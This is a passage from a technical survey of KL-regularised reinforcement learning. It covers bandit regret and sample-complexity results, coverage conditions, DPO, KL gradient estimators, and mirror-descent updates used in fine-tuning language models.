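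An algorithm can use both kinds of penalty, with a weight β₀ on the divergence from the original reference and β₁ on the divergence from the last policy. Each update then gives

π_{k+1}(a) ∝ π_ref(a)^(1−w) π_k(a)^w exp( r̂_k(a)/(β₀ + β₁) ), where w = β₁/(β₀ + β₁)

and r̂_k is the latest estimate of the rewards. With known rewards, the policy converges to the tilted policy at temperature β₀, so β₀ determines where it ends up and β₁ how quickly it gets there. With noisy rewards, it tilts the reference by a weighted average of past estimates, in which each estimate counts w times as much as the one after it. Davey and colleagues analyse this update with a uniform reference and find that a larger β₁ slows learning but can reduce the final error. For example, if β₁ is nine times β₀, averaging cuts the standard deviation of independent errors by 77%, but the policy needs 22 updates to cover 90%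 of the distance to its final log-probability ratios.

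## Learning unknown rewards under KL regularisation

A learner that doesn't know the rewards has to estimate them from noisy observations, and errors in the estimates lead to errors in the policy. With a fixed reference policy and a fixed temperature β, the target is π*, the tilted policy for the true rewards. Small errors in the estimated rewards reduce performance only slightly relative to π*, so learning can take far fewer observations than in an ordinary bandit.

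### Regret and sample complexity

The identity behind the tilted policy gives the shortfall of any policy π in the regularised objective:

J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π‖π*)

Regularised regret adds up this shortfall over T rounds. It suits a learner whose actions matter while it is still learning, such as a website choosing headlines. Sample complexity is the number of observations a learner needs before it can, with high probability, output a policy with a shortfall of at most δ. It does not include the shortfall during learning.

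Ordinary regret instead compares the learner with always playing the best arm. In the four-arm example with a budget of half a nat, π* plays that arm only 22% of the time.

An online learner chooses its own actions, so it can explore those whose rewards are uncertain. An offline learner has only a fixed dataset, usually from the reference policy.

### Why small errors cost so little

Suppose the learner's estimates are r + Δ, where Δ(a) is the error for action a. Its policy π̂ is then π* tilted once more, by the errors:

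π̂(a) ∝ π*(a) exp(ηΔ(a))

Let π_s be the tilted policy for the rewards r + sΔ, which moves from π* to π̂ as s goes from 0 to 1. The earlier formula for how fast the divergence grows under tilting gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) = η ∫₀¹ s Var_{π_s}(Δ) ds ≈ (η/2) Var_{π*}(Δ)

The approximation holds for small errors. Halving every error divides the shortfall by about four, and an error that is the same for all actions causes no shortfall. The average of n observations has a squared error of order 1/n, so the shortfall is of order η/n, and about η/δ observations are enough to reduce it to δ.

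A learner that takes the arm with the highest estimated reward can lose as much reward as the size of its estimation errors when two arms are nearly tied. Its worst-case loss after n observations is then of order 1/√n, so it needs about 1/δ² observations to reduce the loss to δ. For δ = 0.001, that is a million observations instead of the 1,000η needed under KL regularisation, ignoring constants.

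*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* uses a similar argument to bound the shortfall by η times the average squared error under a policy between π* and π̂. Earlier analyses of the same objective used the average absolute error, which gave 1/δ².

In the four-arm example with β = 0.331, overestimating only arm 4's reward has the following effect.

| Error in arm 4's reward | Learned probability of arm 4 | Shortfall in the objective |
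|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.225 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.252 | 0.0007 |
| 0.1 | 0.282 | 0.0029 |
| 0.2 | 0.347 | 0.0127 |

Now suppose every arm's reward is unknown and each observation has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. For large n, the expected shortfall is about 1.1/n if the n observations are spread evenly over the four arms, and about 2.2/n if they come from the reference policy. More than half of the second figure comes from arm 4, because the reference policy selects it only 5% of the time.

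### Coverage

Coverage describes how well data from the reference policy determine the rewards of the actions that matter. One measure is the coverage coefficient D², the largest ratio of the squared difference between two reward functions at an action to their average squared difference under the reference policy. The maximum is over all actions and all pairs of reward functions the learner regards as possible. If the arms' rewards are unrelated, D² is one divided by the smallest reference probability, or 20 in the four-arm example. If rewards are linear in d known features, a well-chosen reference policy can keep D² of order d, however many actions there are.

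Single-policy concentrability asks only whether the reference policy covers π*. Its usual measure is

C = max_a π*(a)/π_ref(a)

In the example, C is 4.5. It can never exceed e^η when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Another measure is the largest ratio of a policy's probability to the reference's, among all policies within a given KL divergence of the reference. A KL limit does not keep this ratio small. In the earlier example with a one-in-a-million success rate, a budget of one nat allows a ratio of 95,000.

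*Sharp Analysis* shows that a learner can avoid paying for poor coverage throughout training by sampling in two stages:

1. Draw about η²D² log N actions from the reference policy, where N is the effective number of possible reward functions, and fit a reward function by least squares.
2. Draw about (η/δ) log N actions from the tilted policy for the fitted rewards, then refit using all the data.

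The first stage reduces every reward error to at most about 1/η. The intermediate policy's probabilities are then within a constant factor of those of π* and the final policy, so the second stage collects data where it is needed. Coverage affects only the first stage and does not multiply 1/δ. In the four-arm example with δ = 0.001, the two stages take about 180 and 3,000 draws, ignoring constants and logarithms. A bound of order ηD²/δ for data from the reference policy alone would give 60,000 draws.

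The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that the true reward function is among those the learner considers. More data cannot correct feedback that systematically measures the wrong thing. The paper also proves that, for η > 4 and small enough δ, some problems require at least the smaller of (η/δ) log N and (1/δ²) log N observations, up to a constant factor.

The same rates hold when people compare two responses instead of scoring one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of preferring one response is a logistic function of the difference in rewards. If rewards can be as large as B, both sample sizes increase by a factor of e^B, which is about 22,000 for B = 10. Large differences are hard to estimate from comparisons because the better response almost always wins.

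### Exploring online

*Sharp Analysis* requires a reference policy that covers every relevant action. An online learner can instead add a bonus to each reward estimate, with larger bonuses for actions it has tried less often. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that such a method has regularised regret of order η d log(NT), where d is the eluder dimension, which roughly measures how long predictions that fit all the earlier data can keep turning out wrong on new observations.

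*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives sharper results for K arms with unrelated rewards. Its algorithm, KL-UCB, adds a bonus proportional to 1/√m to the average reward of an arm tried m times. It then tilts the reference policy by these estimates and samples an arm from the result. KL-UCB differs from the similarly named kl-UCB algorithm described earlier, which uses KL divergence to calculate the bonuses.

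With high probability, the bonuses make every estimate too high, so every Δ is positive. Actions with larger Δ then also have larger squared errors. Moving from π* to π̂ shifts probability towards these actions, so the average squared error is highest under π̂, which collects the data. The error soon becomes small for an arm the learner takes often, and rarely taken arms contribute little to the average. Over m pulls, the contributions of one arm add up roughly as 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which grows like ln m.

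| Strength of regularisation | Regret of KL-UCB | Lower bound for any algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, η ≤ √(T/K) | order ηK log² T | order ηK log(T/(η²K)) |
| Weak, η ≥ √(T/K) | order √(KT log T) | order √(KT)/log K |

The upper bounds omit logarithms of K and of the allowed failure probability. The lower bounds are for the worst-case reward function, so some bandits can be much easier.

The boundary between strong and weak regularisation is where β equals the error in each arm's average reward, which is about √(K/T) after T rounds spread over K arms. Learning is fast once β exceeds this error, which eventually happens for any fixed β. In the four-arm example it takes only a few dozen rounds, ignoring constants.

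Ji and colleagues simulated four-armed bandits for a million rounds, both without regularisation and with η between 5 and 500. They varied the differences between the arms' rewards and recorded the highest regret at each round. Without regularisation, the highest regret grew like √T. With regularisation, its growth slowed over time, more clearly for smaller η. This matches the theory, although a simulation can cover only some of the possible bandits.

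The bonus may be unnecessary if regularisation is strong. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, analyse a learner that fits the rewards and samples from the resulting tilted policy without a bonus. With rewards between 0 and 1, the probabilities of an action under any two tilted policies differ by a factor of at most e^(2η). Every past policy therefore provides some data about every action the current policy might take. The regret is at most of order

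η e^(2η) log T log(NT)

This bound doesn't depend on the eluder dimension, but it grows exponentially with η. For K unrelated arms, the eluder dimension is about K log T, so this bound is better than the one for the method with a bonus only when e^(2η) is below about K. With a million arms, that means η below about 7.

Wang and colleagues tested both approaches on a problem with three contexts, three actions and five possible reward functions. Over 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling had much lower regret at small and moderate η, while the method with a bonus did better when η was large. The experiment supports the predicted trade-off but not the size of the bound, since e^(2η) is 485 million at η = 10, far more regret than any learner could accumulate in 5,000 rounds.

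### Learning from a fixed dataset

An offline learner can't test whether it has overestimated the reward of an action that is rare in its data. The standard remedy is pessimism, which subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each estimate. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shows why this works especially well with a KL penalty. If every Δ is negative, meaning that every reward is underestimated, moving from π* to π̂ shifts probability towards actions with smaller errors. The average squared error is therefore highest under π*, so the reference policy needs to cover only π*.

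Their sample size is of order (η/δ) log N times a coverage coefficient averaged over π*. In the four-arm example, this coefficient is about 8.2, compared with D² = 20 for covering every arm. They also construct problems in which any offline algorithm needs a number of observations proportional to C/δ. In the worst case, coverage therefore multiplies the total number of observations needed for offline learning, whereas in two-stage sampling it affects only the number needed at the start.

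Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, find the best possible rates for unrelated rewards, up to logarithms. With S contexts, K arms and n observations, the worst-case shortfall is of order

- ηSKC/n if η is below √(n/(SKC))
- √(SKC/n) if η is above √(n/(SKC))

In the four-arm example, SKC is about 18, so the faster rate applies from roughly 160 observations, again ignoring constants.

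Whether coverage is needed depends on the divergence. With a Pearson χ² penalty, as long as no action's probability reaches zero, the shortfall is exactly (η/2) Var_ref(Δ), where the variance is taken under the same reference policy that generates the data. Zhao and colleagues prove that no coverage condition is needed for χ² and other divergences with a strongly convex f. In their linear bandit simulations, the choice of reference policy still affected the shortfall under KL when samples were large, but had almost no effect under χ². With handwritten digits, the effect under KL also disappeared as the dataset grew. The two penalties have different optimal policies, so these results do not show that χ² gives a higher reward.

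### Fast rates with the reference first

Penalising KL(π_ref‖π) instead also allows a rate of 1/δ. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves this for pessimistic learners. For unrelated rewards, the sample size is of order ηC²SK/δ, where C now refers to the optimal policy for this penalty. Previous work had a rate of 1/δ² and required the reference policy to cover a much larger set of policies.

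They needed a new proof because, even if all errors have the same sign, the shortfall need not be controlled by the error at one end of the path from π* to π̂. The new proof bounds it by

2η Σ_a π*(a)² Δ(a)² / π_ref(a)

C appears squared because of the square of π*, and this can make the bound much larger. With a budget of 0.5 nats in the four-arm example, C is 8.2 when the reference is the first argument of the KL divergence and 4.5 when the new policy is. The best known lower bound is of order ηSK/δ and uses a uniform reference policy, so whether any dependence on C is necessary is still open. Weak regularisation leads back to the slower rate here too, but the exact point at which this happens is also open.

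### What the faster rate measures

A learner can have zero regularised regret and still rarely take the best arm. In the four-arm example, π* earns 0.332 less per round than a policy that always takes arm 4. A learner that used π* from the start would have zero regularised regret after 10,000 rounds but ordinary regret of about 3,300. Ji and colleagues give a similar warning about their regret bounds.

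Strong regularisation also makes learning easier because it moves the optimal policy towards the reference policy, which the learner already has. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reference policy's regularised value is at most 1/(8β) below the optimum. At β = 12.5, it is within 0.01 of the optimum before the learner has made any observations.

The advantage over ordinary bandits also concerns the worst case, where two arms may differ by as little as the estimation error. When the difference is fixed, choosing the better arm can become reliable much faster. Suppose two arms differ by 0.5 in mean reward, the noise has variance 1, and the learner tries each arm 100 times. Choosing the arm with the higher average has an expected loss of about 0.0001. A learner with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy has an expected regularised shortfall of about 0.0024. Doubling the data divides the expected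 loss by about 700 but only halves the regularised shortfall.

Setting β close to zero does not give a faster way to find the best arm. To guarantee an expected reward within δ of the highest, the learner can set β = δ/ln(1/p*), using the earlier bound of β ln(1/p*), where p* is the reference probability of the best arms. But η/δ then becomes ln(1/p*)/δ², which is the slower rate again.

Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proves that the same change of rate occurs in long decision problems. The rewards there are known, but the learner has to estimate how actions lead to new states, using a simulator that it can query at any state and action. If K is the number of state-action pairs and H is the effective length of the problem, the required number of simulated transitions is of order

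KH³/(δ max(δ, β))

up to logarithms, provided δ is small enough. The rate is 1/δ when δ is below β and 1/δ² when δ is above it. The reference policy's coverage doesn't matter because the learner can query rare actions directly.

A calculation in Liu's lower bound shows how the two rates join. Suppose the reference policy takes two arms equally often, their rewards differ by D, and a learner that cannot tell which is better also takes each half the time. Its regularised shortfall is

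β ln cosh(D/(2β))

This is about D²/(8β) when D is much smaller than β, and it approaches D/2 as β tends to zero. With noise of variance 1 and n observations per arm, a difference of D = 1/√n is hard to detect.

| β | Shortfall at n = 100 | Shortfall at n = 10,000 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00125 | 0.0000125 | 100 times |
| 0.1 | 0.0120 | 0.000125 | 96 times |
| 0.01 | 0.0431 | 0.0012 | 36 times |
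| 0 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 10 times |

### Learning with a hard budget

All of these theorems fix the temperature in advance. No published result appears to bound the regret or sample complexity of a learner that must stay within a hard KL budget while learning both the rewards and the temperature. *Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Linear Constraints* (2024) studies a related problem, but a KL budget is a known, nonlinear constraint.

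Some conclusions follow directly from the earlier formulas. In a bandit without contexts, the learner can always keep to the budget, because the divergence depends only on the two policies, not on the rewards. If it uses the whole budget, its loss in expected reward is exactly β KL(π̂‖π*), where β is the correct temperature for the true rewards. When the rewards differ clearly and the budget binds, small reward errors cause proportionally small errors in the temperature, so the loss is still quadratic in the reward errors. In the four-arm example with a budget of 0.5 nats, overestimating arm 4's reward by 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers the expected reward by 0.0004, 0.0014 and 0.0049 respectively.

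But no guarantee of order 1/δ observations can hold for every set of rewards, because the correct β shrinks with the differences between them. Take two arms that the reference policy chooses equally often, with a budget of half a nat. The optimal policy takes the better arm 95% of the time, however small the difference D. A learner that cannot tell which arm is better loses at least 0.45D in one of the two cases. Since differences of order 1/√n are hard to detect from n observations, the worst-case loss is also of order 1/√n, and reaching accuracy δ takes about 1/δ² observations.

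## The same objective in language model fine-tuning

In language model fine-tuning, the context is the prompt x, the action is the complete response y and the reference policy is usually the starting model. For each prompt, the best policy is again the tilted policy:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(η r(x, y) − A(x))

The main training methods differ largely in how they avoid or approximate the log-partition function A(x), which covers too many responses to compute exactly.

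### The divergence of a whole response

The divergence of a response adds up token by token:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[ Σ_t KL( π(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π_ref(·|x, y_<t) ) ]

where y_<t is the text before token t. The new model writes that text, so only the passages it actually reaches count. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* uses this identity to show that treating the response as one action is equivalent to treating every token as an action, as long as later tokens are not discounted. In the usual implementation, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it, each token carries its own share of the penalty while the reward arrives only at the end.

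A fixed KL budget per response therefore allows less divergence per token as responses get longer. Ziegler and colleagues' target of 8 nats for 24 tokens would allow 0.0004 nats per token over a 20,000-token chain of reasoning. A drift of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 0.24 nats over 24 tokens and 200 nats over 20,000.

Longer responses do not in themselves require the optimal policy to diverge more from the reference. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the tilted policy's divergence is at most 1/β, because a larger penalty would outweigh any possible gain. If an automatic check determines success and the reference policy passes with probability p, a divergence of ln(1/p) is enough to pass every time, regardless of response length. Length matters because training also changes wording that has no effect on the reward, and those changes accumulate over the response. A penalty on the total divergence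 can then favour shorter responses simply because they contain fewer changed tokens.

### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the tilted policy as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(ηr) as the likelihood. Training on the KL-regularised objective minimises KL(π‖π*), so it is a form of variational inference, which fits a manageable distribution to a posterior that is hard to compute.

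In the four-arm example, suppose a judge accepts an arm with probability exp(η(r − 1)). At the temperature that uses a KL budget of half a nat, the judge accepts arms 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.049, 0.221, 0.546 and 1. Conditioning the reference policy on acceptance gives the optimal policy, (0.109, 0.298, 0.368, 0.225). Rejection sampling performs this update by drawing arms from the reference policy and keeping only those the judge accepts.

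Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why the penalty belongs in the objective. Without it, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring response. They argue that this would be undesirable even if the reward were perfect, because a language model should represent a range of possible texts. They also distinguish between choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to reach the right one in training. Policy gradients and rejection sampling can then be seen as two ways of approximating the same target.

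They also claim that the method succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward. They argue that reward maximisation without a KL term degenerates, while methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. Later experience weakens the first half of this argument. Lambert shows a training run on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with β = 0 and automatically checked rewards. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the divergence rose and then fluctuated, which he describes as healthy.

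One objection to the Bayesian reading is that the best answer to a question is usually not random. A developer who values variety could reward it directly, in which case the KL penalty would only be a convenient way to keep training stable. How persuasive this objection is depends on the model's purpose. There is reason to preserve the prior in a model of human text, but less in an agent meant to choose the best action, unless the reward is unreliable.

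Another difficulty is that Bayes' rule has no adjustable temperature. Suppose the reward model gives one response a 60% chance of beating another. At β = 1, tilting multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by the odds, 60/40 = 1.5. At β = 0.05, it multiplies the ratio by 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300, as if 20 independent judges had all preferred the same response. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on such values of β. They also say it does not explain why reward grows with the square root of the divergence, which the reward-KL frontier explains better.

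### Policy gradients and biased KL terms

A policy gradient method samples responses, then raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. It relies on the identity

∇E_π[r] = E_π[ r ∇ln π(y|x) ]

The gradient of the divergence has the same form, with ln(π/π_ref) in place of r. A developer can therefore subtract β ln(π/π_ref) from the reward, treat the result as a fixed number, and get the right gradient on average.

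Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with others to the same prompt, popularised a different arrangement. It estimates the divergence from samples, adds the estimate to the training loss and lets software differentiate it. The two common estimators, with ρ = π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x), are

k1 = −ln ρ  and  k3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ

Both estimates equal the divergence on average, because ρ averages 1 under the new policy. The second is never negative and usually varies less. But the gradient of an accurate estimate can be inaccurate. Changing the policy changes both the estimate for each response and how often that response occurs, and differentiating the estimate captures only the first effect.

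*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) works out the resulting errors. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tests four arrangements by training two language models on mathematics problems. The middle column below gives the quantity whose gradient each arrangement follows when the response is a single token.

| Estimator and position | Quantity it lowers on average | Result in training |
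|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | KL(π‖π_ref) | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | None, because the gradient averages zero | Often unstable |
| k3 in the loss | KL(π_ref‖π) | Stable |
| k3 in the reward | KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π_ref‖π) | Collapse |

Shah and colleagues suggest that bias and variance caused the collapse in the last row. The difference in the middle column gives a more specific reason. Its second term rewards the policy for moving probability away from responses that the reference would give, and this bonus has no upper limit. For instance, with two arms that are equally likely under the reference, moving to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 should incur a penalty of 0.37β. With k3 in the reward, it earns a bonus of 0.14β instead.

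Putting k3 in the loss reverses the direction of the divergence, which changes the best policy. In the four-arm example at β = 0.331, the best policy becomes (0.160, 0.185, 0.209, 0.446), with an expected reward of 0.706. Its divergence in the usual direction is 0.78 nats, whereas the intended penalty with the same β would give exactly 0.5. Tang and Munos observed this change in the final policy in simulated bandits with 100 arms.

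The effect on real models is less clear. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss gave similar curves of reward against divergence. They suggest that the model stayed close enough to the reference for the two directions of the KL divergence to be nearly equal. The choice mattered much more when they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a large divergence. The correct gradient reduced the divergence, while k3 in the loss made little progress.

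Shah and colleagues found an advantage for k1 in the reward even in ordinary fine-tuning. At β = 0.05, Qwen2.5 7B scored 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions outside the training domain. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gains were 16% and 4% respectively. However, they compared models at the same β rather than the same divergence. The two arrangements restrain the policy to different extents, and lower values of β generally gave higher scores, so some of the advantage may come from weaker effective regularisation.

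In a response of several tokens, each token affects the divergence at later ones. Suppose a model's first token is X or Y with equal probability, as under the reference. After X, its next-token distribution matches the reference, but after Y it diverges by one nat. Choosing Y more often would increase the total divergence, but a loss that handles each token separately has zero gradient at the first token, because the probabilities there match the reference. The correct gradient also accounts for the divergence that follows each token. In their imitation experiment, Tang and Munos found that including these later effects reduced the divergence faster.

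A developer can also make the KL estimates less noisy by computing the average over the next token exactly, since the model already computes probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) derives an unbiased gradient estimator from this idea, although the text before each token still has to be sampled.

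### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, eliminates the partition function by comparing two responses to the same prompt. Rearranging the formula for the tilted policy expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β ln( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β A(x)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Both rewards contain the same term β A(x), so it cancels:

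P(y₁ preferred) = σ( β ln(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β ln(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)) )

DPO replaces π* with the model in training and maximises the likelihood of the recorded preferences. Each comparison with winner y_w and loser y_l adds this loss:

−ln σ( β ln(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β ln(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

This requires no separate reward model and no new responses during training. In the four-arm example, the optimal policy's log-ratios for arms 4 and 2 are 1.50 and −0.01. Multiplying their difference by β = 0.331 gives 0.5, which is the difference in the two arms' rewards. The formula therefore predicts that people would prefer arm 4 about 62% of the time.

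Because of the cancellation, the loss depends only on the difference between log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the log-probability of the losing one falls further. Lambert's lecture describes a remedy from 2024 that adds a term rewarding a high absolute probability for the preferred response. When each pair has only one label, the loss also keeps falling as the difference between the log-ratios grows, at any β, so it does not identify the finite difference that the tilted policy should have.

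### Regression onto the log-ratio

The same rearrangement allows training by ordinary least squares. The tilted policy satisfies

ln( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) = η r(x, y) − A(x)

for every response, so a developer can fit the model's log-ratio to the right-hand side. The responses do not have to come from the current model. This is useful when many machines generate text in parallel and some finish after the model has changed.

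The remaining problem is how to handle A(x). *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes several solutions. Some methods train a second network to predict A(x), and others estimate it by averaging the other terms of the equation over a group of responses. REBEL fits the difference in reward between two responses, which cancels A(x) as in DPO, but it uses numerical rewards instead of preferences.

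*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* applies the relation to individual tokens. It defines the value of choosing a token as β ln(π/π_ref) plus the value of the text so far. It trains this sum by regression, so improving the value estimates also improves the policy. A separate language model, acting as judge, preferred this method's responses more often than those from Proximal Policy Optimization.

### Mirror descent with a mean-reward baseline

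The simplest way to deal with the log-partition function is to replace it with an average reward. Xu and colleagues report that Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K1.5 and K2 models this way. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that K2 has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time.

The method is a form of policy mirror descent, which uses the latest policy π_k as the reference for each update. With the prompt left out of the notation, let Δ(y) be the reward of response y minus the average reward under π_k. The next policy minimises

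E_{π_k}[ ½ ( ln(π(y)/π_k(y)) − Δ(y)/β )² ]

Exact tilting would subtract β A(1/β) from the reward instead of the average reward. The two are close when β is large, but β A(1/β) is higher. In the four-arm example at β = 0.331, it is 0.503, while the average reward is 0.32. Subtracting the average reward gives target log-ratios that are too high, and the resulting probabilities would add up to more than one. The best valid policy can therefore only approximate these targets.

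To find that policy, write s(y) for ln(π(y)/π_k(y)) and add a Lagrange multiplier for the total probability. The derivative of the loss is zero when

s(y) + (λ/β²) e^(s(y)) = Δ(y)/β

Here the unknown appears both on its own and in an exponent, so the Lambert W function solves the equation. The theorem of Xu and colleagues states that the unique minimiser is

π_{k+1}(y) = π_k(y) exp( Δ(y)/β − W( (λ/β²) exp(Δ(y)/β) ) )

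where W is the principal branch and λ ≥ 0 makes the probabilities add up to one. With M₁ = E_{π_k}[exp(Δ/β)] and M₂ = E_{π_k}[exp(2Δ/β)], the constant satisfies

β² M₁(M₁ − 1)/M₂ ≤ λ ≤ β² ln M₁

When the rewards are known, these limits give a starting interval for bisection. In the four-arm example, λ/β² lies between 0.19 and 0.55, and the solution is 0.316. The new policy is (0.171, 0.355, 0.323, 0.151), with an expected reward of 0.587 at a divergence of 0.29 nats. Exact tilting at the same β would give a larger divergence of 0.5 nats. The new policy's expected reward is only about 0.001 below the best possible at 0.29 nats.

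The W term takes more from the log-ratios of responses with high rewards, whereas exact tilting subtracts the same constant from all of them. Xu and colleagues prove that the update also solves an ordinary regularised problem:

maximise E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_k) − (λ/(2β)) χ²(π‖π_k)

Here χ² is the average under π_k of (π/π_k − 1)². This extra penalty grows with the square of the probability ratio, so it discourages large increases in the probability of rare responses. The equivalence follows from setting the derivative of this objective to zero, which gives the earlier equation for s(y), up to a constant chosen so that the probabilities sum to one.

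Suppose right answers have reward 1, wrong answers have reward 0, and the current success rate is p. For small β, exact tilting multiplies the probability of each wrong answer by about e^(−1/β)/p. The mean-reward version multiplies it by about e^(−p/β), which is a far smaller reduction when p is small. The table shows one update at β = 0.05.

| Success rate before | After exact tilting | After the mean-reward update | KL of the mean-reward update (nats) |
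|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.999% | 37.9% | 1.09 |
| 10% | over 99.999% | 90.0% | 1.76 |
| 50% | over 99.999% | 99.998% | 0.69 |

As β approaches zero, λ/β approaches p(1 − p), so the χ² penalty does not disappear with the KL penalty. The penalty for raising the success rate from p to q is then about (q − p)²/2 in units of reward. As q approaches 1, this penalty grows at a rate of 1 − p per unit of q, while the reward grows at a rate of 1. The KL penalty therefore only has to balance a net gain of p per unit of q, which is why the exponent is p/β instead of 1/β.

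Caution is valuable because the developer sees only a few responses per prompt. Take a prompt with a success rate p of 1% and a group of 16 responses, again with β = 0.05. About 85% of such groups contain no correct answer and so give no reason to change the policy under either method. If one answer is correct, estimating the partition function from the other 15 responses sets a target log-ratio of −17.3 for each wrong answer, while the mean-reward version sets a target of −1.3. The partition-function method therefore alternates between no change and a drastic one, depending on whether the group happens to contain a correct answer. Xu and colleagues find that it needs on the order of 1/p responses per prompt before its estimates become reliable.

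**Experiments.** The experiments used two Qwen models, trained on mathematics problems. In each round, the model generated 16 responses to each of 512 prompts and was then updated 16 times. Rewards were −1 and 1, so each β below is equivalent to β/2 with rewards of 0 and 1. The scores are percentages on two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. GSPO is a variant of GRPO designed to be more stable for models that activate only some of their parameters at a time, like the larger model here.

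| Model | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 17.1 | 10.5 | 13.8 |
| | GSPO | 15.5 | 12.0 | 13.8 |
| | Policy gradient with fresh responses | 18.7 | 18.3 | 18.5 |
| | Mean reward, β = 0.005 | 19.7 | 19.5 | 19.6 |
| | Mean reward, β = 0.01 | 17.6 | 17.5 | 17.6 |
| | Mean reward, β = 0.02 | 22.5 | 16.7 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO | 36.6 | 27.9 | 32.2 |
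| | GSPO | 53.3 | 34.6 | 44.0 |
| | Mean reward, β = 0.01 | 50.0 | 35.1 | 42.6 |
| | Mean reward, β = 0.1 | 50.8 | 37.2 | 44.0 |

On the smaller model, the mean-reward method matched the policy gradient with fresh responses while taking 0.0126 milliseconds per token instead of 0.0569, mostly because generating responses in large batches is faster. The scores do not change smoothly with β, so differences of about two points may be noise. On the bigger model, the method had a large advantage over GRPO, but GSPO closes the gap without a χ² penalty, so this advantage alone does not support the theory. The version that estimates the partition function is a closer test. It was highly unstable and could collapse even at a much larger β, as expected from the analysis of small groups.

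### Fixed references and resets

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that keeping the reference fixed at the starting model can make training extremely slow. In its one-prompt example, the starting model gives an optimal response with probability at least 1/6. Gradient ascent raises the expected reward at every step, but for a while it makes that response exponentially rare. Getting within δ of the best reward takes a number of steps exponential in 1/√δ, even with exact gradients and a KL penalty of any strength.

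The four-arm example shows how this can start. If each arm has its own adjustable logit, a policy gradient changes that logit in proportion to the arm's probability times its advantage over the average reward. At the reference policy, this product is 0.072 for arm 3 and 0.034 for arm 4, so the logit of arm 3, the second-best arm, rises faster because that arm is more probable. Tilting changes the logits in proportion to the rewards, so the best arm's logit always rises most.

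A strong penalty would keep the model from losing good responses, but with a fixed reference it would also allow little improvement. Mirror descent resets the reference to the latest policy, so regularisation can be strong at every update while the changes add up. Huang and colleagues prove that if each update closely approximates the tilted policy, the shortfall after N updates is at most ln(2C)/(ηN). Here C is the expected number of responses that must be sampled from the starting model to find an optimal one, averaged over prompts. For most prompts, the policy after each update is also at least half as likely as the starting model to give an optimal response.

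Several algorithms provably meet this condition, including the Kimi method with a mean-reward baseline. The complete guarantees assume a simplified model that adjusts weights on fixed features, with rewards that are linear in those features. The slow example was deliberately chosen to be difficult, so it does not show how often real training runs stall this way.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resetting the reference with keeping it fixed and lowering the penalty weight to β/i in stage i. The two methods would produce identical policies if every stage reached its optimum. In practice, lowering β worked better than keeping it constant, but resets worked better still. The paper suggests that each reset keeps the model near the responses where the reward model has just proved accurate. It also reports that more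 training steps between resets gave a better trade-off, at least for a 1-billion-parameter summarisation model.

### Which recipes keep the penalty

By 2026 many published recipes had dropped the penalty for diverging from the starting model, especially for reasoning and tool use. Lambert's lecture covers several of them, and Huang and colleagues discuss those that reset the reference policy.

| Recipe | KL term towards a reference model | Reason given |
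|---|---|---|
| Open Instruct, an open training library | Kept, with β = 0.05 in the loss | – |
| ProRL | Kept, with periodic resets | A fixed reference can let the penalty dominate the loss |
| GLM-5 | Removed | Faster improvement |
| Kimi K2 to K3 | None | – |
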